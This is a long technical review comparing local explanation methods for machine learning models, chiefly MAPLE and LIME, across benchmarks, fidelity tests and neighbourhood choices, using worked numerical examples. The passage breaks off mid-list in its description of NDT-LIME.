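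The empty explanation gives a baseline for judging MAPLE's error of 0.206 on Housing. For a linear model with uncorrelated columns, where the columns and the output each have a standard deviation of 1, the squared slopes add up to 1. The empty explanation's error at σ = 0.1 is therefore 0.10, about half of MAPLE's. The real model may well be steeper, since correlated columns and curvature both allow larger slopes, but its squared slopes would have to add up to more than 4 for MAPLE's explanation to score better than the empty one.

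### What a wider test changes

When Plumb and colleagues raised σ from 0.1 to 0.25 in the third experiment, MAPLE had a lower error than LIME on only four datasets. LIME did better on three, the ones with the most features. Plumb and colleagues argue that 0.25 is too wide for a test of local explanations, so the results at 0.1 should count for more.

This argument has some force when columns are strongly correlated. In the earlier example, where two columns have a correlation of 0.99, noise of 0.1 keeps the points realistic, but noise of 0.25 shifts the gap between the columns by 2.5 times its normal variation. The wider test therefore queries the model at many combinations of values that hardly occur in the data. LIME draws points there, but MAPLE has almost no rows to learn from.

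The argument is much weaker when the columns are unrelated. With 100 such columns, noise with σ = 0.25 moves a point by about 2.5, while two random rows are about 14 apart. Even the wide test therefore uses points far closer to the instance than the rows MAPLE uses to explain it.

The value of 0.1 is also a choice, and it puts LIME at a disadvantage. LIME's default surrogate averages over a region roughly nine times as wide as the one in the test when binning is off and the data has ten columns. If binning is on, the surrogate ignores any change that stays inside a bin.

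If the noise scale of Smoothed LIME or the Gaussian version of GLIME equals the test's σ, the method minimises the causal local metric directly, and with enough points no other linear explanation can do better. The ranking of LIME and MAPLE also depends partly on which method's neighbourhood is closer to the test's. MAPLE's lead is most convincing on the four datasets where it held at both scales. The 2018 experiments give no reason to prefer either method for tables with many features.

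The experiments are also small. A NeurIPS (2018) reviewer pointed out that the largest dataset had only 2,214 rows and asked for a test with more data and a more complex black-box model. The third experiment covers one type of model and compares MAPLE with one configuration of LIME. The same reviewer asked for SILO's scores on the causal local metric. Plumb and colleagues replied that SILO's explanations are more complex because it uses many more features. That is true, but without SILO's scores, readers can't tell how much of MAPLE's advantage comes from the forest's weights and how much from its choice of features.

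### XAI-Bench: five measures, no overall winner

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, tested LIME, MAPLE and several other methods on artificial data. Because they knew the exact distribution of the data, they could calculate what the model's output would be on average if a feature's value were unknown. Their library, XAI-Bench, has five measures:

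- **Faithfulness** is the correlation between the features' weights and how much the output changes when one feature at a time becomes unknown.
- **Monotonicity** checks whether features have steadily changing effects when one adds them in order of their weights.
- **ROAR** (remove and retrain) removes the features that the explanations rank highest, retrains the model and measures the effect on its performance.
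- **GT-Shapley** is the correlation between the weights and the exact Shapley values.
- **Infidelity** compares the change in output after noisy changes to the input with the change that the weights imply.

The next table gives the scores for a neural network and for decision trees on two simulated versions of real datasets. Each cell lists LIME's score, then MAPLE's. Higher is better except for infidelity.

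| Measure | Neural network | Tree, wine data | Tree, forest fire data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.524, 0.478 | 0.368, 0.034 | 0.449, 0.080 |
| Monotonicity | 0.517, 0.543 | 0.547, 0.520 | 0.598, 0.561 |
| ROAR | 0.432, 0.432 | 0.738, 0.818 | 0.616, 0.696 |
| GT-Shapley | 0.711, 0.530 | 0.745, 0.685 | 0.779, 0.804 |
| Infidelity | 0.053, 0.019 | 0.234, 0.234 | 0.077, 0.077 |

Liu and colleagues' scores for the neural network don't support their claim that MAPLE performed most consistently across the five measures. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for dependent features, beat MAPLE on four of the five and never ranked below third among the seven methods compared, while MAPLE ranked fourth twice.

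Infidelity is the measure closest to the causal local metric. It compares changes in output, so error at the instance doesn't affect it and it tests only the weights. MAPLE had the best infidelity score of the seven methods on the neural network, which is independent evidence for the accuracy of its weights on that model. MAPLE and LIME tied on the two trees.

MAPLE's faithfulness scores were barely better than those of random weights for both trees. This is probably because of the problem noted earlier with forests that split too finely. If MAPLE's forest reproduces the tree's leaves, the neighbours all have the same output and the slopes are near zero. A slope of zero is correct for a tiny change to the input, but faithfulness measures the effect of a much larger change, which often moves the instance into another leaf. Yet MAPLE also had the best ROAR score of all the methods, including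 LIME, on both trees, so how accurate it appears depends heavily on the measure.

MAPLE had an advantage over LIME on some of the data with correlated features. When Liu and colleagues raised the correlation between features to 0.99, LIME's faithfulness fell by as much as 90%, while MAPLE's stayed fairly stable on two of the three types of dataset they plotted.

A small difference between MAPLE and LIME can also depend on which implementation of LIME the researchers ran. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) added its own implementation to XAI-Bench and compared it with the official package at the same sample size. The new implementation did better in 36 of 63 comparisons, only slightly more than half.

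### Models with known contributions

Carmichael and Scheirer (2021), in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers*, built models for which the correct explanations are known. Each model is a sum of separate effects, some involving several features, so its output splits exactly into contributions. They compared these contributions with explanations from LIME, MAPLE, SHAP and two other methods on thousands of synthetic tasks and several real datasets. SHAP did best overall, but all the methods began to fail as the data gained more dimensions and the models more interactions.

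These results don't conflict with MAPLE's lead over LIME on the causal local metric, because that metric measures how well an explanation recovers a feature's slope, while Carmichael and Scheirer's framework measures how well it recovers the feature's contribution. They note that a feature can have a negative slope and still make a positive contribution. For example, if a lender's model lowers its output as debt rises, the slope for debt is negative for every applicant, but an unusually small debt raises the model's output for the applicant who has it.

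### Scores at the instance itself

Some later comparisons still score explanations only at the instance being explained. *RL-LIM* (Yoon, Arık and Pfister, 2019) compares LIME, SILO and MAPLE with its own method, which trains a neural network to choose the rows for each local fit. MAPLE's R² was well above LIME's on Adult, an income dataset, and on a weather dataset. But the paper measures fidelity by comparing the surrogate with the black-box model at the explained instance, so the empty explanation would score perfectly. The result shows that MAPLE reproduces predictions more closely than LIME does, but not which method's slopes are better.

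Yoon and colleagues also criticize MAPLE for training its forest without any feedback on how good the later linear fit is, a criticism that doesn't depend on this score. Their method trains the weights on that feedback, although its reward also comes from the error at the instance.

### A test from 2026

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) ran LIME and MAPLE with default settings on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten instances from each. They converted every dataset into on/off columns, with four quantile bins for most numerical features. They generated test points by flipping each on/off column of the instance with a probability of 27%. They measured fidelity error as a quarter of the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the model's outputs over these points.

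LIME had the lower error on the ten datasets with up to 69 on/off columns, and MAPLE on the six with 149 or more. The following rows are a selection:

| Dataset | On/off columns | LIME | MAPLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.108 | 0.284 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.144 | 0.269 |
| Student Performance | 69 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.190 | 0.188 |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.018 | 0.014 |
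| Musk | 644 | 0.118 | 0.095 |

This is the opposite of the 2018 pattern, in which LIME did better on the tables with the most features. Much of the difference probably comes from the length of the explanations. Koriche and colleagues limited LIME to five coefficients but didn't limit MAPLE, which used an average of 598 on the largest dataset. Five coefficients can't capture much when hundreds of columns are relevant, so MAPLE's lower error there isn't evidence that it uses a better neighbourhood. An explanation with 598 coefficients is also too long to be of much use to a person.

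MAPLE's extra coefficients didn't help on the smaller tables. On Credit Approval, its error was 0.284, while a linear fit that Koriche and colleagues ran for comparison, with no limit on the number of coefficients, had an error of 0.090, so MAPLE was far from the best linear fit over the test points. One reason may be that MAPLE gives most weight to points that share leaves with the instance, while the test covers a broad region in which more than a quarter of the columns have changed.

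The test also differed from MAPLE's normal use because Koriche and colleagues gave every method the same 5,000 perturbed points. MAPLE's forest therefore learned from synthetic points around one instance instead of real rows from the whole table. The test gives evidence about how well MAPLE weights points, but not about how well it uses the structure of real data.

Koriche and colleagues also checked whether each surrogate reproduced the model's output at the instance. LIME failed to do so in all 160 cases and MAPLE in 84% of them. MAPLE matched the output every time only on Medical Charges, where it returned a zero-slope explanation, a constant with no feature effects. Its fidelity error on that dataset was 0.013, compared with 0.001 for every other method.

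### Speed and recent use

The comparisons also give conflicting results on speed. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* reports that MAPLE was among the faster methods in XAI-Bench and the official LIME among the slower ones. In the tests by Koriche and colleagues, MAPLE was consistently slower than LIME and needed 57.7 seconds per explanation on the largest dataset. MAPLE was probably slower there because each instance had its own perturbed points and so needed its own forest, instead of sharing one with the whole dataset.

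Such comparisons now include MAPLE less regularly. *Interpretable Mesomorphic Networks for Tabular Data* (2023), which proposes neural networks that explain their own predictions, used MAPLE as one of its baselines on XAI-Bench. A follow-up, *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026), used the same benchmark but compared its networks only with LIME, SHAP and random weights. Koriche and colleagues had to adapt MAPLE's code to a current version of Python because the official repository had not changed since its release.

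## What MAPLE can detect and what it still leaves to choice

MAPLE's slopes can completely miss an abrupt effect. In the loan model where income and debt interact, the top quarter of incomes starts at 58,000 and the applicant earns 62,000. If every tree separates the top quarter from the rest, MAPLE gives weight only to people who earn at least 58,000. Among them the output doesn't depend on income, so the slope for income is zero. The slope for age, which affects nobody's output, is also zero. Yet a 5,000 drop in income would cut this applicant's output from 0.70 to 0.30.

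### Why a zero has two meanings

A tree splits where the response changes most, so a supervised neighbourhood tends to stop at a jump. Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the output is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it. For an instance at 0.45, the supervised neighbourhood tends to stop at 0.5. A neighbourhood based only on distance includes points on both sides, and a straight line fits them badly.

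| Rows used, all with equal weight | Slope | Surrogate's output at the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Every row below the step, as in MAPLE | 0 | 0 |
| Every row within 0.2 of the instance | +3.5 | 0.375 |

MAPLE's surrogate is exactly right at the instance but doesn't show that the column matters. The distance-based surrogate does show this, but it is wrong at the instance, and its slope doesn't match any real change in the output, since moving from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the output by 1, not 0.35.

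An experiment by Liu and colleagues fits this account. They trained a linear regression, a decision tree and a neural network on the same kind of simulated data, in which the response changes only in steps. LIME's faithfulness was similar for all three models, but MAPLE's was much lower for the decision tree, the only model whose output is certain to change in jumps. They didn't test whether the jumps caused the drop.

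### Looking at the neighbours

Plumb and colleagues suggest two checks that use the local training distribution (MAPLE's weights over the training rows) to detect what the slopes miss.

The simpler one is a boxplot of the neighbours' values for each feature, with the instance's value marked. The box spans the middle half of the values. In the step example, the neighbours lie evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the box runs from 0.125 to 0.375 and the instance, at 0.45, falls outside it. A box that is not centred on the instance suggests that the forest has excluded the rows on one side because their responses differ.

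But a box can be off-centre for harmless reasons. If a column has no effect, the neighbours cover its whole range, and an instance at 0.95 will lie outside the box simply because it is near the end of the data.

A grid search can tell these cases apart. It moves one feature across its range, keeps the others fixed, and recomputes the weights at each value. For an idealised forest with small leaves, the neighbours' median would behave like this:

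| Value of the feature | Linear effect | Step at 0.5 | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | about 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.49 | about 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | about 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | about 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

With an S-shaped effect, the median would hardly move along the flat ends and would follow the feature through the steep middle. Plumb and colleagues tried the checks on linear, S-shaped and step effects, using 200 points with five features, only one of which affected the response. That is an easy test, because when several features are active, the trees have to split on several features and may never split on a weaker one.

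The result also depends on the forest's settings. If each tree makes only one split, the best place to split a linear effect is its midpoint, so the effect produces exactly the pattern in the step column.

The grid search makes no new calls to the black-box model, because the weights depend only on the forest. But if the model is easy to call, a more direct method is to vary the applicant's income along the same grid and read the model's output, which would show where the jump is and that its height is 0.40. MAPLE's grid search is most useful when many calls are impractical, or when the responses are recorded outcomes that can't be queried again.

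Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Forest Guided Smoothing*, measure how widely a forest's weights spread around an instance along each feature. In a simulation with five features, the neighbourhoods were narrower along the two that mattered. So when a feature's slope is zero, a narrow neighbourhood suggests that the feature has an abrupt effect, and a wide one suggests that it is irrelevant. The measure works less well right beside a jump, where the neighbourhood is off-centre and so seems wide when measured from the instance. In the step example, the neighbours' typical (root-mean-square) distance from the instance is 0.25, compared with 0.29 if the feature had no effect.

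### Reusing a stored explanation

People often learn how a model works by applying the explanation of one case to the next. Plumb and colleagues consider this safe if the new point looks typical of the local training distribution behind the stored explanation.

This can give a different answer from distance. Someone on 56,000 is closer in income to the applicant who earns 62,000 than someone on 90,000 is, but falls below the jump and outside the range of the rows that MAPLE used. The stored explanation therefore covers only the person on 90,000, who is inside that range.

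*ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the model's outputs to judge whether a local explanation can be reused for other data points. It starts with many local explanations and looks for a small subset, called a proxy set, that can replace the full set. An explanation counts as faithful for a data point if its error there is at most ε, a chosen threshold, and the user can require the proxy set to cover a given share of the data.

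Checking the error directly catches cases where a point resembles the old neighbours but has a different output. But an explanation can predict the right output and still have the wrong slopes. If the threshold allows an absolute error of 0.10, a constant explanation of 0.70 would count as faithful for every high earner, even though it leaves out the effect of debt. Both methods also need a cut-off, one for how typical a point must be and the other for how much error to accept.

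### The leaf size as a hidden kernel width

As noted earlier, the minimum number of rows in a leaf takes over part of the kernel width's role, since larger leaves let in less similar rows. Suppose some of the trees separate the top quarter of incomes, and the others have such large leaves that they stop before making any split. With the on/off features that LIME uses, the coefficient for the applicant's large debt is then:

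| Share of trees that separate high earners | Debt coefficient |
|---|---|
| None | −0.050 |
| One third | 0 |
| Half | +0.025 |
| All | +0.100 |

Changing LIME's kernel width moved its coefficient across the same range. A MAPLE user may not notice there is a choice to make, because MAPLE's wrapper in the SHAP package has no setting for the forest.

The number of trees matters less, although adding trees makes the weights more stable between refits. But if every leaf holds a single row, a forest of ten trees can give weight to at most ten rows, which is too few to estimate ten slopes and an intercept.

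Cross-validation can choose a leaf size that predicts well, but that size can be too small to show a feature's effect. In the loan model, as noted earlier, the forest with perfect predictions splits too finely to show the effect of debt.

There is little evidence on whether the explainers that best reproduce a model's predictions also give the most faithful explanations. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) tested this in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* Over seven combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation between predictive accuracy and fidelity ranged from 0.20 to 1.00. Each correlation compares only four or five explainers, so the individual values are unreliable, and they don't justify treating predictive accuracy as a substitute for fidelity.

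Verdinelli and Wasserman plot each slope over a range of kernel widths instead of choosing one. They replace the forest's weights with a smooth kernel of the same shape and multiply its size by a number h, where h = 1 keeps the original scale. In their simulation, the slopes at h = 0.1 and 0.5 were uninformative, while those at 1 and 2 clearly identified the two features that mattered.

The size of a slope also depends on h. At the centre of that simulation, the true slope of the stronger feature is 25, but the best straight line over the feature's whole range has a slope of about 13. Both slopes are correct at their own scale, as are the slopes LIME gives at different kernel widths.

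Their method also gives each slope a standard error, which MAPLE's basic procedure doesn't. In a model of Covid-19 deaths, the slope for the share of people staying at home was 0.148 (standard error 0.056) in New York County and 0.204 (standard error 0.159) in Elkhart County, Indiana, so only the smaller slope was clearly different from zero.

### One list of features for everyone

MAPLE's single feature ranking can miss a feature whose effects on different groups cancel out, as in the earlier loan model. The theory behind the ranking doesn't cover such cases.

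MAPLE's ranking affects only the regression, so a feature that drops off the list can still shape the weights through splits lower down in the trees. MAPLE can also keep every feature if that lowers its validation error. Neither point helps much in a table where debt ties with 50 irrelevant columns at the bottom of the ranking. MAPLE would have to include about half of them before debt, and if it stopped earlier, the explanation would contain no debt coefficient.

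Experiments support the broader worry about interactions but don't identify the ranking as the cause. Carmichael and Scheirer found that explainers made errors on models with many interactions, including explainers that don't rank features at the root.

Correlated features distort the ranking in a different way. If two features are almost identical, about half of the trees that would have split on one will split on the other, so each gets roughly half the score. A feature that would have scored 10 alone gets about 5 and drops below an unrelated feature with a score of 6.

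In tests by Liu and colleagues, MAPLE's faithfulness mostly held up when features were strongly correlated, while LIME's fell. Their measure draws each missing value from its distribution given the other features, so it uses only realistic combinations, and MAPLE learns from the same kind of data. The result therefore supports using MAPLE for questions about realistic changes, but not for questions about changing one feature while a nearly identical one stays fixed.

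### The data MAPLE needs

All of this assumes that the training rows include enough people like the applicant. When they don't, a leaf with a minimum size has to include people who are less similar. If few past applicants were over 80, the neighbours of an 85-year-old might mostly be in their sixties. The instance would then lie far above the box in the boxplot, but it would also do so if there were a jump.

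If MAPLE is explaining a black-box model, the user can fill the gap by creating extra rows and running the model on them, but must then choose how to sample those rows, as with LIME. If the responses are recorded outcomes, only collecting more data will help.

MAPLE can also need a lot of data and computing time. In an earlier version of their evaluation, Carmichael and Scheirer obtained explanations from MAPLE for 80% of 2,000 synthetic models. They attribute the failures to its inefficient use of background data and the amount of computation it needs. LIME explained only 39%, but its failures had other causes, typically models that accept only a narrow range of inputs.

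Images and text are harder for MAPLE because a tree tests one feature at a time, and a single pixel is weak evidence of what a picture contains. If a handwritten digit moves slightly to one side, many pixels change and the picture may end up in different leaves, although a person would see the same digit. Word counts have a similar weakness, since two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word.

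Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on small images of handwritten digits, giving the explainers each image as a list of pixels. They measured the cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, where 0 is perfect. MAPLE scored 0.318, LIME 0.253 and SHAP 0.049. The gap between MAPLE and LIME is modest, and LIME also beat MAPLE on five of the six combinations that used tabular data, so the result isn't strong evidence that images pose a special problem for MAPLE.

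Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest using influence functions to define the neighbourhood for images, since forests are less suited to them. Influence functions estimate how much each training example affects a neural network's prediction, and these estimates could replace the forest's weights. Computing them requires access to the network's internals, and the paper does not test the idea.

### What local linear forests add

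In *Local Linear Forests*, Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues start from the same weights as SILO and MAPLE but penalise large slopes:

minimise Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) × (yᵢ − μ − θ·(xᵢ − x))² + λ × (sum of the squared slopes)

Here μ is the prediction at the instance, θ holds the slopes and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, a few noisy neighbours can produce a steep slope by chance. The small forest from earlier, with two trees and six rows, shows what λ does for the instance at 2.5:

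| λ | Slope | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.38 |
| Very large | 0 | 2.25 |

With no penalty, the result is the same as SILO's, and with a very large one, it is the ordinary forest's average. Cross-validation sets the penalty somewhere in between. The penalty makes predictions steadier but pulls real slopes towards zero, so it is a third possible reason for a small coefficient. MAPLE may have the same problem, since Carmichael and Scheirer describe its local fit as a ridge regression too.

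The method also grows its trees differently. Before each split, it fits a ridge regression to the rows in that part of the tree, then splits on the residuals. The trees therefore don't use splits on linear trends that the final regression can model. In a simulation with 600 rows, an ordinary forest split most often on the feature with the strongest linear effect, while a local linear forest rarely split on it.

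This splitting rule could make MAPLE's checks easier to read. A feature with a purely linear effect would have a wide neighbourhood and a clear slope, an irrelevant feature would have a wide neighbourhood and no slope, and a feature with an abrupt effect would have a neighbourhood that stops at the jump. But the rule would ruin MAPLE's feature ranking, because a strong linear feature would hardly ever appear at the root. Friedberg and colleagues designed the rule for prediction and didn't test it for these checks or for ranking features.

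A further change, called honesty, keeps the trees from fitting noise. Each tree uses one part of its data to choose the splits and another to supply the neighbours.

The gains in prediction look substantial. On a standard test function, SILO reduced the mean squared error of a random forest by about 5%. Local linear forests reduced it by 20% to 70% in six settings with the same function. The comparison is only approximate because the 5% figure comes from the SILO paper, not from a rerun under the same conditions.

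Jumps remain a weak point, because the theory assumes that the response is smooth. Friedberg and colleagues simulated two approximate steps, where they expected ordinary forests to do better, but local linear forests had the lower error in all six settings. Each step is gradual, though, rising from 12% to 88% of its height over 40% of the feature's range, so the test is weak evidence of how local linear forests would handle a sudden jump like the one at 58,000.

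For explanations, the largest gap is that the method uses slopes to improve predictions, and Friedberg and colleagues leave estimating the slopes themselves to future work. The method's confidence intervals are only for the prediction μ, and on the standard test function, the intervals labelled 95% contained the true value 59% to 75% of the time.

A related method can measure a jump whose location is already known. *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) fits a separate local linear forest on each side of a known boundary, such as the cut-off score for a scholarship, and compares the two predictions at the boundary. For the loan applicant, fits on either side of 58,000 would give 0.30 and 0.70, and the difference of 0.40 is the effect that MAPLE's zero slope doesn't show. MAPLE's grid search could suggest where to put the boundary. With noisy outcomes, though,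 the jump should be measured on different data from those used to locate it, because a search for the largest change tends to exaggerate its size.

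## Testing explanations when the test also needs a neighbourhood

A fidelity test can also miss a jump that MAPLE's slopes miss. For the applicant who earns 62,000, a slope of zero for income is exactly right at every income within 3,000 of that figure, so a test limited to that range finds no error. If a test of the same explanation covers incomes up to 8,000 away, a quarter of the test points fall below the jump at 58,000, where the surrogate is wrong by 0.40.

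LIME's R² measures how well the surrogate matches the model only on the points LIME drew. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, recommend holding out some perturbed points for testing, which would show whether the surrogate had merely fitted noise in a small sample. But test points from the same neighbourhood can't show whether another neighbourhood would have given the opposite answer.

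### Two surrogates that swap places

Suppose a black-box model has one input that runs from −1 to 1, and the instance being explained is at 0. The model's output has a slope of −1 within 0.1 of the instance and a slope of 1 elsewhere.

A line fitted to points within 0.1 of the instance has a slope of −1, while one fitted to the whole range has a slope of +0.70. Both match the model exactly at the instance, and their R² values on the points used to fit them are 1.00 and 0.96, respectively. A user who saw either score would think the explanation was excellent, even though the slopes have opposite signs.

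The next table gives each line's typical (root-mean-square) error when the test points are spread evenly up to a given distance from the instance.

| Test radius | Narrow line, slope −1 | Wide line, slope +0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.09 |

The narrow line does better below a radius of about 0.25, and the wide line does better above it. Testing on held-out data still requires choosing a neighbourhood. If the held-out rows are spread evenly over the range, testing on all of them gives the last row of the table, where the wide line does better. Testing on only the tenth nearest to the instance gives the first row, where the narrow line does better. MAPLE's lead over LIME shrank similarly when Plumb and colleagues widened the noise in their causal local metric.

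### Eight methods as one kind of approximation

Han and colleagues put the neighbourhood into the definition of an explanation. In their framework, an explanation is

g* = the g in G that minimises the average of ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) over noise ξ drawn from Z

Here G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones, and ℓ is a loss that compares g with the black-box model f. The noise ξ perturbs the instance x, and the distribution of the noise, Z, defines the neighbourhood. The user must also choose how to combine the noise with the instance, for example by addition or multiplication.

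Han and colleagues show that eight common methods fit this description with a linear g. They differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

| Method | How it perturbs the instance | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME, a LIME variant for continuous inputs | Adds normal noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds normal noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds normal noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradients |
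| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies all features by one random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies all features by a factor close to 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches features off, as its kernel dictates | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Switches off one feature at a time | Changes in output |

The LIME in this table is simplified. Switching a feature off sets it to zero, and each feature stays on half the time before weighting. This is closer to LIME for images than to LIME for tabular data. Han and colleagues also point out that an on/off surrogate for a model with continuous inputs isn't strictly an approximation of that model, because the surrogate and the model take different inputs.

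### Why no explanation fits everywhere

They then prove what they call a no free lunch theorem. The argument has four steps.

1. For each candidate g, find its largest error over all possible inputs. Let d be the smallest of these largest errors, so that every g in the family is wrong by at least d somewhere.
2. Take any explanation g* that fits well in its own neighbourhood.
3. Find the input where g* is most wrong. By the definition of d, the error there is at least d.
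4. Define a second neighbourhood as the straight line from the instance to that input. It contains the bad input, so the largest error of g* in this neighbourhood is at least d.

In the example with one input, d is about 0.16, because no straight line stays closer to the model than that over the whole range. The narrow line's largest error is 1.80, at the ends of the range, and the wide line's is 0.17, at points 0.1 away from the instance.

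The theorem proves less than its name suggests because it guarantees only one badly fitted point, which may hardly change the average error. The second neighbourhood can also extend as far as the inputs do. Nor does the theorem prove that another explanation would do better there. For example, the wide line has a maximum error of 0.17, which is close to the lowest any line can achieve. If the family contains the black-box model itself, d is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any error.

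Han and colleagues found experimental evidence that rankings do reverse. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features and explained its predictions for 100 test points. They then changed the features each method ranked least important and measured how far the output moved. If the ranking is good, the output should move little.

LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when features were replaced with zero, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best when normal noise was added instead. The pattern held for other models, for a dataset of home-equity credit applications and for a test on the most important features. In each test, the methods that did best were mostly those whose own perturbations resembled the test's. The ranking in a benchmark that reports only one kind of perturbation therefore depends partly on which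 kind was chosen.

### What the framework recommends

Han and colleagues propose choosing among methods with a check called model recovery. If the black-box model is simple enough to belong to G, the method should return that model exactly for some setting of its noise.

If a linear model's output rises by 0.002 for each 1,000 of income, methods that add noise return that slope, 0.002, for the applicant on 62,000. Methods that set income to zero return 0.124, the slope times the income. Only the methods that add noise pass, so for continuous inputs Han and colleagues recommend C-LIME, SmoothGrad or Vanilla Gradients, or corrected versions of Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. For binary inputs, they recommend LIME, Kernel SHAP or Occlusion. For other discrete inputs, they find none of the eight methods suitable and advise designing a new one.

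The check is also meant to catch features whose influence a method misses. A method that switches features off tests each feature at only two values. If the output is the same at both, the feature looks irrelevant, even if the output rises and falls in between.

Model recovery favours slopes over contributions, but a user may want a contribution. The 0.124 correctly measures what this income adds compared with an income of zero. The check also doesn't determine how large the neighbourhood should be. C-LIME passes it at any noise scale, and Han and colleagues leave users to choose a neighbourhood that suits their context.

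*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) is harsher about complex models. It argues that a single local explanation gives no tangible information about the decision function unless one can assume that the model is simple or the explanation robust. For example, the narrow line's slope of −1 at the instance is compatible with any output at 0.2. A reader who is also told that the line is exact up to a distance of 0.1 can use that claim and check it.

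### Tests with a known answer

Some researchers avoid fidelity scores by building data for which they know the relevant features. In one simulation from *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations*, three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The response is 1 if the first two both exceed −1/3, and 0 otherwise. When the second feature is below −1/3, changing the first doesn't change the response, so the first feature's importance should be zero.

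The paper trained random forests on 400 such points and scaled each method's values so that the largest was 1. Over 50 simulated datasets, the values that should have been zero had an average size of 0.411 for LIME, 0.232 for SHAP and 0.009 for CLIQUE, the paper's own method.

CLIQUE moves one feature through 25 values across its range, keeps the others fixed, and records how much the prediction error rises. If the output never changes, the result is zero by construction, so the test checks the property CLIQUE was designed to have. The paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't a general ranking.

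LIME's answer is also reasonable for a wide neighbourhood. Two thirds of the points have a second feature above −1/3, so moving the first feature past −1/3 raises the average response over the whole table by 0.67. The 0.411 figure applies only to LIME's default width, since narrower kernels did better, as noted earlier.

The known answer also depends on a choice of neighbourhood. In the paper, the first feature counts as important at a point where both features equal 0.9, because moving it below −1/3 changes the response. The rule's gradient at that point is zero, since no small change affects the response. The test therefore measures importance by large changes to a single feature, and a method that correctly described the effect of small changes would score lower.

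The explainers were also describing a trained forest, while the known answer describes the rule behind the data. If the forest learned the boundary slightly wrong, an explainer that reported the forest's boundary accurately would score lower. In a harder simulation, a switch decides which of two groups of five features drives the response, and a neural network learns this from 1,000 rows with 101 features. LIME's values matched the switch when the features had a correlation of 0.25, but not when it was 0 or 0.5. Uncorrelated features should be the easiest case, so the trained network or chance may be responsible for this pattern, and the test can't distinguish either from a fault in LIME.

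### A piecewise model that LIME explains badly

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, remove the second difficulty by giving LIME the rule itself as the black-box model. Their simplest rule has six independent features, spread evenly between −1 and 1:

- if X₆ is at most 0, the output is X₁ + X₂;
- if X₆ is above 0, the output is X₃ + X₄.

The test ignores the switch X₆ and checks whether a method's two highest-ranked features are the two that the rule uses for that instance. Two further rules use curved pieces and products of features instead of straight pieces. The table gives the share of relevant features that each method found over 50 runs.

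| Method | Straight pieces | Curved pieces | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, their own method | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| LIME, default settings | 53% | 43% | 44% |
| Shapley values, computed exactly | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LOCO, the same list for every instance | 50% | 50% | 50% |

LIME finds about half of the relevant features, which is what someone would find by guessing if they knew which features each rule uses anywhere but nothing about the switches.

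The default kernel explains much of this. With six columns and quartile bins, only about 52% of the total weight falls on the instance's own side of the switch, so LIME averages two different models almost equally. A relevant feature gets a coefficient of about 0.52 in absolute value if its value lies in an outer bin, but only 0.17 in an inner bin. An irrelevant feature in an outer bin gets 0.48, so LIME often ranks it above a relevant feature in an inner bin. When both features are in outer bins, the gap between 0.52 and 0.48 is small enough that sampling noise at 5,000 points can reverse their order.

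R-LOCO groups rows by how much worse the prediction becomes without each feature and averages within each group. The test suits this method because the rules consist of the kind of region it is designed to find. Even so, R-LOCO found only two thirds of the relevant features in the rule with products.

LIME failed on this test despite having exact outputs, independent features and a one-line rule to explain, so there is little reason to trust its default settings on a trained network that contains similar switches. The 53% rate doesn't carry over to such networks, since it depends on the number of columns, the bins and the position of the switch. A method's success on this test carries over even less, because a trained model may have no clean regions at all. Amoukou and Brunel caution that a true explanation is hard to define outside settings like this one.

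They also tried LIME on real data. They trained a random forest on 80% of 1,000 German credit records with 20 columns, and explained its predictions for the rest. When they halved the kernel width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. Some of these were probably so close to zero that a new sample alone could have flipped them. Because the correct explanations aren't known, the experiment can't show which width was right.

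### A surrogate that can bend

The fidelity of a surrogate that can bend depends less on the test radius. In the example with one input, a line with a kink on each side of the instance would match the model at every radius. HF-LIME's hinges work this way. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) goes further and replaces the linear surrogate with a tree converted into a small neural network.

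1. The method, NDT-LIME, perturbs the instance and weights the points as LIME does.
2. It fits an ordinary decision tree to the black-box outputs.
3. It turns the tree into a network by replacing each yes-or-no test with tanh(γ × (value − threshold)), which moves gradually from −1 to 1. A larger γ makes the change more abrupt.
4. It trains this network to match the black-box outputs more closely.
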